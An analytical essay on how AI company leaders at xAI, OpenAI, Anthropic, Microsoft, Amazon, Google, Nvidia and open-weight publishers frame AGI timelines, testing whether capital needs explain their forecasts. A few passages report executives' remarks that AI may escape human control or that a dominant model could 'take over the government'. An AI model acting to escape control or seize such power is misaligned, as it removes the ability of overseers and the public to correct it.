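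By Musk's own ranking, customers choosing a model that week had good reason to pick a rival's. The promise about Grok 5 gave them a reason to wait, and it gave engineers with several job offers a reason to consider xAI. The five-year forecast does much less to sell Grok, because few people choose a chatbot for what AI might do in 2031. In the same interview, Musk said that humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, which probably doesn't help sell Grok either.

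Economic theory suggested that a challenger slightly behind the leaders would give even bolder dates than they do. Musk was less bold than OpenAI's president, Brockman, about AGI itself. Eleven days before Musk placed AGI in a future model, Brockman had said he believed it was already here. The claim about all digital work by the end of 2027 fits the prediction better, since it gives a year for AI that is superhuman across a huge range of jobs.

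### OpenAI

In January 2025, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI had traditionally described AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Futurism pointed out that the claim fitted OpenAI's business pitch that it could build such AI with enough money and computing power.

Altman was more exact in private. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* cites a *New York Times* report that, shortly before the inauguration, he told Trump the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Under the incentive explanation, he should have been more cautious in private than in public. He wasn't, but Trump was not a neutral listener, because as president he could help with power plants and permits.

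Two weeks after the blog post, rumors spread that OpenAI was about to reach superintelligence, and Altman told his fans to lower their expectations, as Fortune (2025) reported. The next day he was at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. The timing would be odd if he was adjusting his claims to attract capital. He may have worried that exaggerated rumors would make the next product look disappointing.

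By September his forecast was looser. Fortune (2025) later reported that he told *Die Welt* he would be very surprised if there weren't "extraordinarily capable" models by 2030 that could do things people can't. Calculators and chess programs already did things people can't, so the forecast depends heavily on what he meant by "extraordinarily capable".

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI replaced AGI with a more specific goal. Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company planned to have an AI "research intern" that would significantly speed up human researchers by September 2026. The Decoder reports that the company aimed to have a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that he would rather define this goal than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

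Of OpenAI's dates, its 2028 target for an automated researcher most clearly matches its need for money. When OpenAI announced the target, it had just completed a restructuring that removed limits in its nonprofit charter and gave it new ways to raise capital, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports, alongside the research goals, that OpenAI was also planning to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. People who finance data centers need to believe that larger models will be worth paying for several years from now, and the prospect of an automated researcher in 2028 gives them a good reason to.

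Dates for a particular job are still more useful than a date for AGI, because outsiders can ask whether the system does the job. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met its goals. In August 2026, Pachocki said that Astra, which the company hadn't yet released, was the promised intern, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). OpenAI has also published that its research organization used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labor in mid-August. This ratio measures the amount of work the agents do and doesn't show how much they discover.

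OpenAI's leaders also kept using the word AGI, and their statements are hard to reconcile. In December 2025, Altman said that AGI "kind of went whooshing by", as quoted in The Atlantic's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* In July 2026, he said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August, he gave a date in an interview with *TIME*, published in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Latent Space reports that he estimated OpenAI would declare internally by December that it had achieved AGI.

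Brockman went further at the launch of Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

Altman has been just as inconsistent about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. He said in July 2026 that it had arrived, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But in a podcast released on December 6, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

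If AGI had already been reached by December, it could not still have been approaching in July unless the definition had changed. The same few people at OpenAI seem to mean different things by AGI within months, so treating their statements as successive forecasts of one event is risky.

The change from "soon" to "now" suits a company with a model to sell. In July, Altman described OpenAI's business as selling AI, by which he meant providing the best, most plentiful and most cost-effective intelligence for others to build on. A customer buying that gets more from AGI that has arrived than from AGI due in 2029. But Altman and Brockman would also have started using the present tense if they were sincerely impressed by their models, which did improve greatly in those months.

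Cause and effect are just as hard to separate in OpenAI's product plans. In a spring 2026 interview, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that text models were "going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just abandoned video generation to concentrate on a "superapp" for coding, chat and browsing. Brockman presented his forecast as the reason for that choice, and it may well have been, but it also justified a choice OpenAI had already made.

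In the autumn of 2026, Altman combined claims of imminent progress with warnings. "Take our word for it", he told Axios (2026) the day before Astra came out, promising "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". He could make this promise without evidence, but listeners would be able to check it fairly soon. He added that progress on safety would probably set the pace of releases from then on. By early December, he was saying that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knew of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

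He and Brockman also wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence could get, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). None of these statements gave a date for AGI, and a limit could delay OpenAI's own products. But the statements also make the company's models sound extremely powerful, so they don't clearly count for or against the incentive explanation.

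### Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" because he considers AGI overhyped, according to The Atlantic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), he uses it for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at once. That is a much more demanding standard than outperforming people at most paid work, so predicting one by a given date is quite different from predicting the other by that date.

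Amodei's dates have been fairly steady. In January 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* he was relatively confident that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over the next two or three years. At a meeting in Paris soon afterward, he expected a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. In a March letter to the White House science office, Anthropic estimated that powerful AI would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. The company had just raised $3.5 billion, so it wasn't short of money at the time. But the letter also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and more government testing of models, and both seem more urgent if powerful AI is less than two years away. Governments can therefore be as important an audience as investors for an early date.

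At Davos in January 2026, the moderator asked Amodei whether he stood by his forecast of 2026 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he replied, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off." He reasoned that models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation of models, which are better at both, so development gets faster. He said some of Anthropic's engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought it might take another 6 to 12 months for AI to do most, and maybe all, of a software engineer's job from start to finish.

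Chip manufacturing and training time could slow this loop, because AI can't speed up every part of it. Amodei said it was easy to see how the whole process might take a few years, but very hard to see how it could take longer.

News coverage made these forecasts sound firmer. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote that Amodei had told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. On the panel, Amodei had said "might" and "most, maybe all". Comparing companies through news coverage will therefore overstate how certain the challengers were.

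Amodei's most precise forecast was about programming, and Anthropic earns much of its money from tools that write code. An employer who expects AI to do most of an engineer's work within a year has a reason to start paying for those tools now, though the same forecast could put off the engineers who often choose them. The information explanation also fits, because Anthropic could watch its own staff hand over their coding to its newest models months before outsiders saw them. His remarks at Davos are consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them would require a forecast for which Anthropic's commercial interest and its internal evidence favored different answers.

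In September 2026, Amodei's warnings became more urgent but less specific. He and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, believed something terrifying could happen within months, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026). Amodei argued that a slowdown might allow "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (PBS News, 2026). He didn't say when models would reach those levels, but a delay of one or two years would matter much less if he thought they were 20 years away.

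### Do the dates keep moving back?

Axios pointed out in early 2025 that "a few years" is a convenient forecast, because it is close enough to excite people and far enough away for most of them to forget. A company that used it this way would move its announced AGI date back by about a year every year, while a company with a steady forecast would keep the same date.

Musk comes closest to the convenient pattern. The date he gave in April 2024 was almost 21 months away, and the date he gave in August 2026 was 16 months away. He made the two statements about 29 months apart, and the second date was 24 months later than the first. The milestone also changed, so he didn't simply repeat the old forecast.

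Anthropic's date hardly moved between early 2025 and January 2026, although Amodei's "few years" could mean a later one. OpenAI's date moved earlier rather than being pushed back. Altman allowed up to four years in his forecast to Trump, but only about four months in his August 2026 estimate. Some of that change may have come from a lower threshold for AGI.

The Atlantic noted that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had given fairly similar forecasts of AGI in the late 2020s less than two years earlier, but no longer agreed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all needed enormous amounts of capital throughout this period. That need may explain why their leaders kept talking about early dates, but it can't on its own explain why one date moved back, another stayed the same and another moved forward.

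OpenAI's history is also a small problem for the selection explanation, which requires its founders to have expected AGI early. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman recalls that a decade ago superintelligence felt like a distant dream that he and his colleagues discussed over lunch. Such memories are unreliable, and people can leave good jobs to pursue a distant dream. Still, Altman predicted much shorter timelines after OpenAI began selling AI. The release of ChatGPT gave him an obvious technical reason to do so, as well as a commercial one.

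### Challengers with late dates or none

If dependence on capital produces early dates, Safe Superintelligence should give an especially early one. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started the company in 2024, and it raised about $3 billion with no product or revenue. But when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 how long it would take to build AI that could learn as well as a person and then become superhuman, he answered "5 to 20" years, which means between 2030 and 2045.

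The wide range suits a company that planned to release nothing for a long time, since its investors had agreed to wait. Sutskever also argued that enlarging current systems would not be enough and that the field needed new ideas. If he is right, a small laboratory with less computing power than OpenAI benefits. If larger language models reached superintelligence in 2027, Safe Superintelligence would probably arrive too late to matter.

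Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, depends even more on the leaders being wrong. LeCun, who won computing's Turing Award, left Meta in November 2025 to found it. At Davos two months later, he said that training language models would never produce human-level intelligence, according to Kahn. He argued that language is comparatively easy and that AI also needs a "world model" to predict the consequences of its actions in the physical world. AMI Labs wants to train such models on video. Some video systems predict every pixel of the next frame, but LeCun's approach predicts at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts.

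LeCun called this approach "the next AI revolution" but gave no date for human-level AI in the remarks that Kahn reports. His skepticism is also part of his pitch to investors, because an investor who thinks language models will soon reach AGI has little reason to fund an alternative. The order of events suggests that he did not choose the opinion to suit the company. He already held it at Meta, where he says it made him unpopular, and Meta's decision to concentrate on language models contributed to his departure. This is good evidence for selection, in which the belief leads to the company, although in his case the belief was that the industry was on the wrong path.

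These two companies suggest that a challenger's method predicts its AGI date better than its need for capital does. A challenger that uses the same methods as the leaders benefits from an early date, as long as people think it can catch up. One with a different method benefits if AGI is far enough away, or hard enough to reach, for that method to matter. Both may need investors equally. Because this idea came from these two cases, it needs to be tested on other companies.

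Some young laboratories gave no date for AGI when they announced their launch. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, promising to make AI easier to understand and customize. Its first product lets researchers adapt open-weight models. Periodic Labs, which another former OpenAI research leader co-founded, announced in September 2025 that it would build AI scientists and connect them to automated laboratories. Customers who want to adapt a model this month or find a new material next year don't need a date for AGI.

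A new laboratory can raise a lot of money without promising AGI by a particular year. Investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines within months of its launch and $300 million into Periodic Labs at the start. The founders may privately expect AGI as early as Altman does, and they may have mentioned dates elsewhere.

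## How the cloud companies talk about AGI

Satya Nadella at Microsoft and Andy Jassy at Amazon often talk about AI, but neither appears to have given a date for AGI. They do make other forecasts. Jassy, for example, has told investors how many AI models could handle nearly all business work in three years. When AGI comes up, they usually discuss progress in terms of other measures, such as economic growth or the cost of a finished task.

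Google's leaders do give dates for AGI. Google also has both a hyperscaler's profits and one of the best AI laboratories, so it is the most useful company for testing whether market position matters. The table lists the main statements, along with one from Nvidia, which sells chips to almost every company trying to build AGI.

| Date | Speaker | Milestone | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | World economy growing 10% a year | No date |
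| June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | AGI | Slightly after 2030 |
| January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all of people's cognitive abilities | 50% chance by the end of the decade |
| February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI fully automating most office tasks | 12 to 18 months |
| March 2026 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI that can build a billion-dollar company | Already here |
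| October 2026 | Jassy, Amazon | Six to eight models that can each handle at least 95% of customers' work | Two to three years |
| October 2026 | Jassy, Amazon | Business software that relies heavily on AI | Five to seven years |
| November 2026 | Nadella, Microsoft | AGI reorganizing the economy | No date |
| December 2026 | Nadella, Microsoft | Models good enough for much everyday office work | Already here |

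### Microsoft

The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* reports that in a February 2025 podcast interview, Nadella dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI. He said the real test was whether the world economy grew by 10% a year. Developed economies were growing by about 2% a year, and growth of 10% would cut the time they take to double from 35 years to about seven.

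Nadella's test for AGI, economic growth, is stricter than whether AI matches people at most intellectual work, because companies would also have to reorganize around the technology. A laboratory could build AGI years before the economy passed the test. The test suits Microsoft because it gives customers no reason to leave for the first laboratory that announces AGI, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it a further reason to resist such announcements. But Nadella may simply have believed what he said, and growth is much harder to fake than a milestone that a laboratory defines for itself.

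Later that year Nadella argued that developers of the best models could suffer a "winner's curse". The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably paid too much. Similarly, a laboratory could spend billions on the best model and then watch competitors copy it cheaply. Microsoft sells a platform where businesses put models to use, and Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella explains the AGI "Winner's Curse"* reports his conclusion that this kind of platform will capture the value.

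The Effective Altruism Forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* interprets an interview with Nadella as showing that he doesn't expect AGI any time soon. In it, he called AI a "cognitive amplifier" that makes up for the limits of human reasoning. The phrase fits that interpretation, but someone who expected AGI in five years might use it too, especially when selling software to office workers.

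Nadella's tone changed in 2026. In June he published an essay warning against a future in which a few models took the value out of every industry, and predicted that "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". Battelle (2026) points out in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* that Nadella's solution was convenient for Microsoft. He wanted companies to build their own learning systems, independent of any one model, and they would need firms like Microsoft to help them. Microsoft had announced a set of its own models for businesses the week before.

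Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled" at a press roundtable during Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. Reporters had been asking about Anthropic's new office features, which compete with Microsoft's. The Verge, quoted by Slashdot, reported that he talked at length about what would happen if one model had a monopoly. He said such a model could become a healthcare company or a financial services company, or "take over the government", and that everyone else would become some kind of affiliate of Anthropic.

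Economic theory suggested that a company like Microsoft would give few dates unless a rival was about to take its customers. Anthropic is now such a rival, and Nadella's language about AGI has become much more dramatic, but he still didn't name a year. A warning about monopoly probably serves Microsoft better than a date would. An early date encourages customers to pick the laboratory they expect to win, while the warning gives them a reason to use several models, which they can buy through Microsoft.

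In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay published in December, Nadella (2026) distinguishes building intelligence from building with it, and concentrates on the second. He applies to AI the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that people should search for information only as long as another search is worth its cost.

Suppose a small model processes a claim for 1 cent and gets 97% of claims right, while a frontier model costs 20 cents and gets 98% right. If each mistake costs the company $5, the frontier model saves an average of 5 cents per claim by making fewer mistakes but costs 19 cents more to run, so the company should use the small one. If each mistake costs $50, the frontier model saves an average of 50 cents per claim and is worth paying for.

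Nadella gives the example of Unilever, which first used a frontier model to process trade claims, then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well on the same benchmark at a fraction of the cost. He also recommends "decision engines", small classifiers that choose among fixed options in milliseconds and can decide when a task needs a larger model. He writes that models are "already plenty capable" for much everyday office work. A customer who agrees has little reason to care when AGI arrives.

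Hunt (2026), in *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, considers this a strong argument but a convenient one for the company that offers Copilot. If customers can replace a model within days, its developer can't charge much more than competitors do, and the customers stay with Microsoft. But Microsoft also rents out computers, so it would lose revenue if customers who took the advice used less computing. The advice helps both businesses only if cheaper AI leads customers to use it so much more that total spending rises.

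Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has been much less cautious. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks that people such as lawyers, accountants and project managers do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. The forecast is about as bold as the one Amodei made at Davos a month earlier about software engineers, and it covers many more occupations.

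Microsoft's existing profits can't easily explain Suleyman's forecast. Telling customers that AI will soon do most office work might sell Copilot, but it also gives them reason to ask how many employees will still need Microsoft's software. His job may explain it better, because he has to recruit researchers who could work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. He may also have held these expectations before he joined Microsoft in 2024, having co-founded DeepMind and later the start-up Inflection AI.

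He was much less certain in December 2024, when he was already at Microsoft. He told The Verge that AGI might take up to ten years and that the uncertainty was too great for categorical declarations. This doesn't contradict his forecast about office tasks, because AGI is a higher bar.

*Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed* (Endicott, 2026) contrasts Nadella's view that everyday people want to see the benefits of AI with the "sci-fi futures" that Microsoft's AI leaders describe. Nadella and Suleyman may disagree less about the technology than this contrast suggests. By December, Nadella thought that models could already handle much everyday office work, which is close to what Suleyman had predicted for 2027. They clearly disagree about which facts to emphasize. A study that recorded one AGI position per company would misrepresent Microsoft, whether it used Nadella's position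 or Suleyman's.

### Amazon

Jassy's dated predictions are mostly about customers and capacity. On Amazon's earnings call in October 2026, he predicted that within two to three years, six to eight models could each be capable of at least 95% of workloads (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He expected customers to choose among them for coding, reasoning, speed or cost, and many to use several in the same application. He also thought Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from many developers, could become as large as EC2, its core business of renting out computers.

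Amazon needs this forecast to be roughly right. If one laboratory reached AGI and kept extending its lead, customers would want that laboratory's model, and a marketplace with eight models would be worth much less. Amazon would still earn money if that laboratory rented Amazon's computers.

Jassy supported the forecast with the history of TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models. People had expected TensorFlow to dominate, but its rival PyTorch is now much bigger. This example shows that an early leader can lose, but it doesn't show that many competitors will survive, since PyTorch took most of the market.

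A week earlier, in a longer interview with the venture capital firm a16z, Jassy had described demand for AI as a dumbbell. At one end, a few laboratories buy enormous amounts of computing, and at the other, companies use AI for simple jobs such as customer service. The middle is the software that companies already run their businesses on, most of which barely uses AI. Jassy expected that to change in five to seven years, or between 2031 and 2033.

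Two Chinese reports of the interview give different versions of his prediction. In 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he predicts that many business applications, if not most, will rely heavily on AI by then. In 华尔街见闻's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026), he predicts this for almost all of them. Both report his main condition, that the cost of running models has to fall by a factor of about ten.

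A cost barrier would also help Amazon sell its own Trainium chips, which Jassy presented in the same interview as the way to bring prices down. His forecast seems slow for someone who expects AGI in the next few years. AGI could presumably rewrite old business software itself, and Jassy gave an example of AI already speeding up such work. Six engineers rebuilt the core of Bedrock in 76 days (about 1¼ person-years of work), a job he said would once have taken 40 people a year. If AI already saves that much labor, then either he thinks the price of computing is the main obstacle or he doesn't expect AI to get dramatically better soon, and his public remarks don't show which.

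Jassy also preferred to discuss immediate dangers. According to 虎嗅网, he said people should worry less about outlandish scenarios in which AI destroys humanity and more about cybersecurity, because models can find huge numbers of flaws that people have missed. He warned established companies that they could become uncompetitive in three to five years if they used AI only for small improvements. This warning creates some of the same urgency as an early AGI date, but it pushes customers to buy cloud computing.

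His shareholder letters also emphasize what Amazon's customers get from generative AI. In April 2025 he wrote that it would reinvent virtually every customer experience.

Amazon has a unit devoted to AGI. Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026) reports that the unit develops models partly to power Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. David Luan, who ran the company's AGI laboratory in San Francisco in 2025, defined AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they wanted on a computer. The laboratory's first release was Nova Act, a model that carries out tasks in a web browser.

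Luan's definition makes AGI something close to a very good assistant. It leaves out physical work, as Musk's August 2026 forecast did, and it only requires AGI to "help", which is easier than doing the work alone. A laboratory with this goal can make visible progress every few months without anyone having to say when AGI will arrive. The goal also gives researchers who want to work on AGI a reason to join a company whose chief executive rarely talks about it.

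### Google

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the Davos panel with Amodei in January 2026. He kept to his earlier estimate of a 50% chance that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought programming and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, because a computer can check a program or a proof, while a chemist may have to run an experiment. He also thought AI still could not come up with new questions and theories. Models have improved a great deal since then, and he may well have changed his estimate.

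Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a similar date on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025. He expected AGI slightly after 2030, but said the definition mattered less than the extraordinary progress people would see by then. A few weeks earlier, at the company's annual developer conference, an interviewer asked Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after.

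Pichai gave almost the same date as Hassabis, which counts against the idea that executives who address shareholders avoid dates. He gave it on a podcast, not an earnings call, so he may still be more careful with investors. But Google differs from Microsoft, where the head of the laboratory names a year and the chief executive doesn't.

Like challengers, Google's leaders are therefore willing to name dates, but their dates are later. Different definitions don't seem to explain the whole gap. Amodei's standard for "powerful AI" is also high, but at Davos he expected it around 2026 or 2027. Hassabis thought AI with all human cognitive abilities was as likely to arrive after the end of the decade as before it.

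Google's later dates count against the information explanation, which predicts similar dates from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That explanation does better at explaining why Google talks about dates at all, when Microsoft and Amazon mostly don't. The incentive explanation can account for the later dates, since Google could rely on its search profits if AGI took until 2040. But two people who study the same evidence often make different forecasts, and Hassabis's scientific background may influence his dates more than Google's profits do.

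DeepMind's history is evidence for selection. Shane Legg, who co-founded the company with Hassabis and Suleyman in 2010, published a forecast centered on 2028 at the end of 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up. Google bought it in 2014. By October 2023, DeepMind was part of one of the most profitable companies in the world, and Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. One person's consistency doesn't rule out incentives elsewhere, but Legg's belief clearly came before Google's money.

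Hassabis and Pichai made all of these statements before the third quarter of 2026, when Alphabet's free cash flow was negative. The statements therefore can't show whether Alphabet's new need for investors' patience has affected how Google talks about AGI.

### Nvidia

Nvidia earns money from the race to AGI whoever wins it. Many of its customers needed to raise capital to build AGI, and they bought more chips when investors believed in the technology. Nvidia therefore had some of a challenger's reasons to encourage optimism, but it did not need to raise that capital itself or claim that it would build AGI first.

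Huang's answers depended heavily on the definition of AGI. At Stanford in March 2024, he said that if AGI meant passing every test people could think of, it might arrive within five years. He was less sure about other definitions, because scientists still disagreed about how the human mind works. Two years later, Fridman asked him when AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, but added that AI agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

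Huang's full answer was that AI might create a briefly successful business but couldn't do his job. The headline alone would put him among the boldest forecasters in the industry. Saying that AGI has arrived but that much harder work lies ahead suits a company that wants customers to keep buying chips. It is also a reasonable answer to a question that set such a low bar for AGI. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, reports that the company is looking for a permanent successor. His forecasts may not predict what Nvidia's next chief executive will say.

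### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia and Musk for SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. The promises were voluntary. The one-page text contains no penalties or timeline, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

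Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed it. Seven companies are too few to show that these two, whose chief executives avoid AGI dates, also take superintelligence less seriously. The three challengers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) all signed, as did two of the four hyperscalers. If two of the seven had stayed out at random, the chance that both would be hyperscalers is 6 in 21, or 29%.

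Nadella's other statements also count against this conclusion, because they don't sound like those of someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Two weeks before the lunch, he said that any pursuit of superintelligence must "help humanity" (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). According to Constantin, he admitted on the 20VC podcast in October that he had been wrong to think alignment would come with scale. In his December essay, he wrote that he was glad the accord existed.

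Amazon had also supported part of what the accord asks for. Eleven days before the lunch, a spokesperson told Reuters that companies should release models only when they were ready and safe, though the company did not call for an industry slowdown. Bezos may not have been speaking for Amazon at the White House. Jassy runs the company, and Bezos has helped lead a separate AI start-up, Project Prometheus, since 2025.

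Microsoft and Amazon could have had ordinary reasons not to sign. Zuckerberg, who runs a competitor, came up with the idea and circulated a draft only shortly before the lunch. The companies' lawyers may have wanted more time or objected to outside auditors. Both companies also sell models from other developers and might not have wanted to take responsibility for how those developers control their models.

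Whether a company signs a voluntary safety promise is equally weak evidence of when it expects AGI. A chief executive who thought superintelligence was 30 years away could sign, give up almost nothing, and get credit for caring about safety, while one who expected it in 2028 might refuse because the promise was too weak.

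## How publishers of open-weight models talk about AGI

Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba all publish open-weight models, but their leaders talk about AGI very differently. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, says he doesn't believe in it. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek to pursue it. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has given a keynote about what will come after it. None of the three has committed to a year for AGI.

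### Why a company gives its models away

Suppose a customer of Alibaba's cloud has $100 to spend on AI and pays another company $50 of it to use that company's model. That leaves $50 for computing. If Alibaba offers an equally good model for free, the customer can spend the whole $100 on computing. Some customers will run the free model on another company's cloud, but Alibaba still earns more if over half of its customers stay, leaving aside what the model cost to train. In a September 2025 speech, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu said he wanted Alibaba's Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era. By then Alibaba had released more than 300 of them, and developers had downloaded them over 600 million times.

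DeepSeek sells access to its own models by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and has no large cloud whose capacity it needs to sell. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, companies that run its models on their own machines pay it nothing, but others find it easier to pay DeepSeek to run them. In February 2025, the company calculated that R1, the model that had just made it famous, would bring in an average of $562,027 a day if everyone paid full price. It also reported a profit of 545% on its costs, which implies that the service cost about $87,000 a day to run.

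Cheap, open models also hurt rivals that charge more. DeepSeek's V2 set off a price war in China in 2024, though Liang said that July, in an interview translated by MR Online, that this was an accident. In the same interview he called open-sourcing more a cultural choice than a commercial one, because it earns respect and attracts talented people. He thought a closed model would give a company only a temporary advantage in a field changing so fast.

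Mistral sells mostly to businesses, and it markets its models to them as a way to stay independent. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an essay in which Mensch, Mistral's CEO, argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. A customer that has downloaded a model's weights doesn't have to worry about any of this.

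### What a follower needs investors to believe

Open-weight models are mostly behind the best closed ones, so their publishers' value depends on whether a follower can keep earning money. Suppose the leading model can do 60 of 100 kinds of office task and gains two more each month. A free model six months behind can do 48. If both continue at this pace for a year, the leader will be able to do 84 and the free model 72. Customers will then need to pay the leader only for the 12 kinds the free model can't do, which leaves the follower with a reasonable business.

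But suppose that, at 60 tasks, the leading model becomes good enough at AI research to triple its developer's pace, while the follower's pace stays the same. Six months later the leader can do 96 tasks and the free model 60. If the leader also used its advantage to win the customers, chips and engineers that the follower needs, the follower might never catch up. Investors who expected this would pay very little for the follower's shares, however good its current models were.

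How AGI arrives therefore matters more to a follower than when it arrives. A forecast of 2028 does the follower little harm if every serious laboratory gets there within a year of the first, but even a forecast of 2040 hurts if one company will take the whole market, although the follower can earn money until then. If incentives shape what these firms announce, the firms should describe progress as gradual and widely shared, or deny that there is anything to win. A prediction by an open-weight publisher that one laboratory would suddenly pull ahead of the rest would be evidence against the incentive explanation.

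| Date | Speaker | Statement | When | View of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Liang, DeepSeek | AGI is among the hardest things to attempt next | No date | Mission |
| March 2024 | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AI will change the world | Over 10 to 20 years | Mission |
| April 2024 | Mensch, Mistral | Doesn't believe in AGI | No date | Mistaken idea |
| July 2024 | Liang, DeepSeek | AGI | 2, 5 or 10 years | Mission |
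| September 2025 | Wu, Alibaba | Three stages leading to superintelligence | No date | Shared infrastructure |
| September 2025 | Zhang Peng, Zhipu | AI better than people in some respects, far worse in many | By 2030 | Mission |
| January 2026 | Tang Jie, Zhipu | Machines that think a little like humans | No date | Mission |
| May 2026 | Liang, DeepSeek | AGI arriving with no critical point | No date | Mission |
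| September 2026 | Wu, Alibaba | Machines doing 99.9% of cognitive work | No date | Shared infrastructure |

### AGI as a mistaken idea

According to Fortune (2024), Mensch told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He added that he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI. He was criticizing how other people talk more than making a forecast. Someone could reject the religious tone and still expect software to do most office work by 2030, and Mensch didn't say what he thought AI would never be able to do.

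The later statements of Mistral's CEO, Arthur Mensch, suit a company that is trying to catch up. In February 2026 he said that when American executives warned about extreme risks, they were often trying to divert attention (*CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*). In September he told CNBC that the American laboratories' lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would close much of the gap (Constantin, *A cover for the negligence*, 2026). On October 8, two days after Mistral launched its Large 4 model, he told French radio that Mistral was only a few months from catching up (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026).

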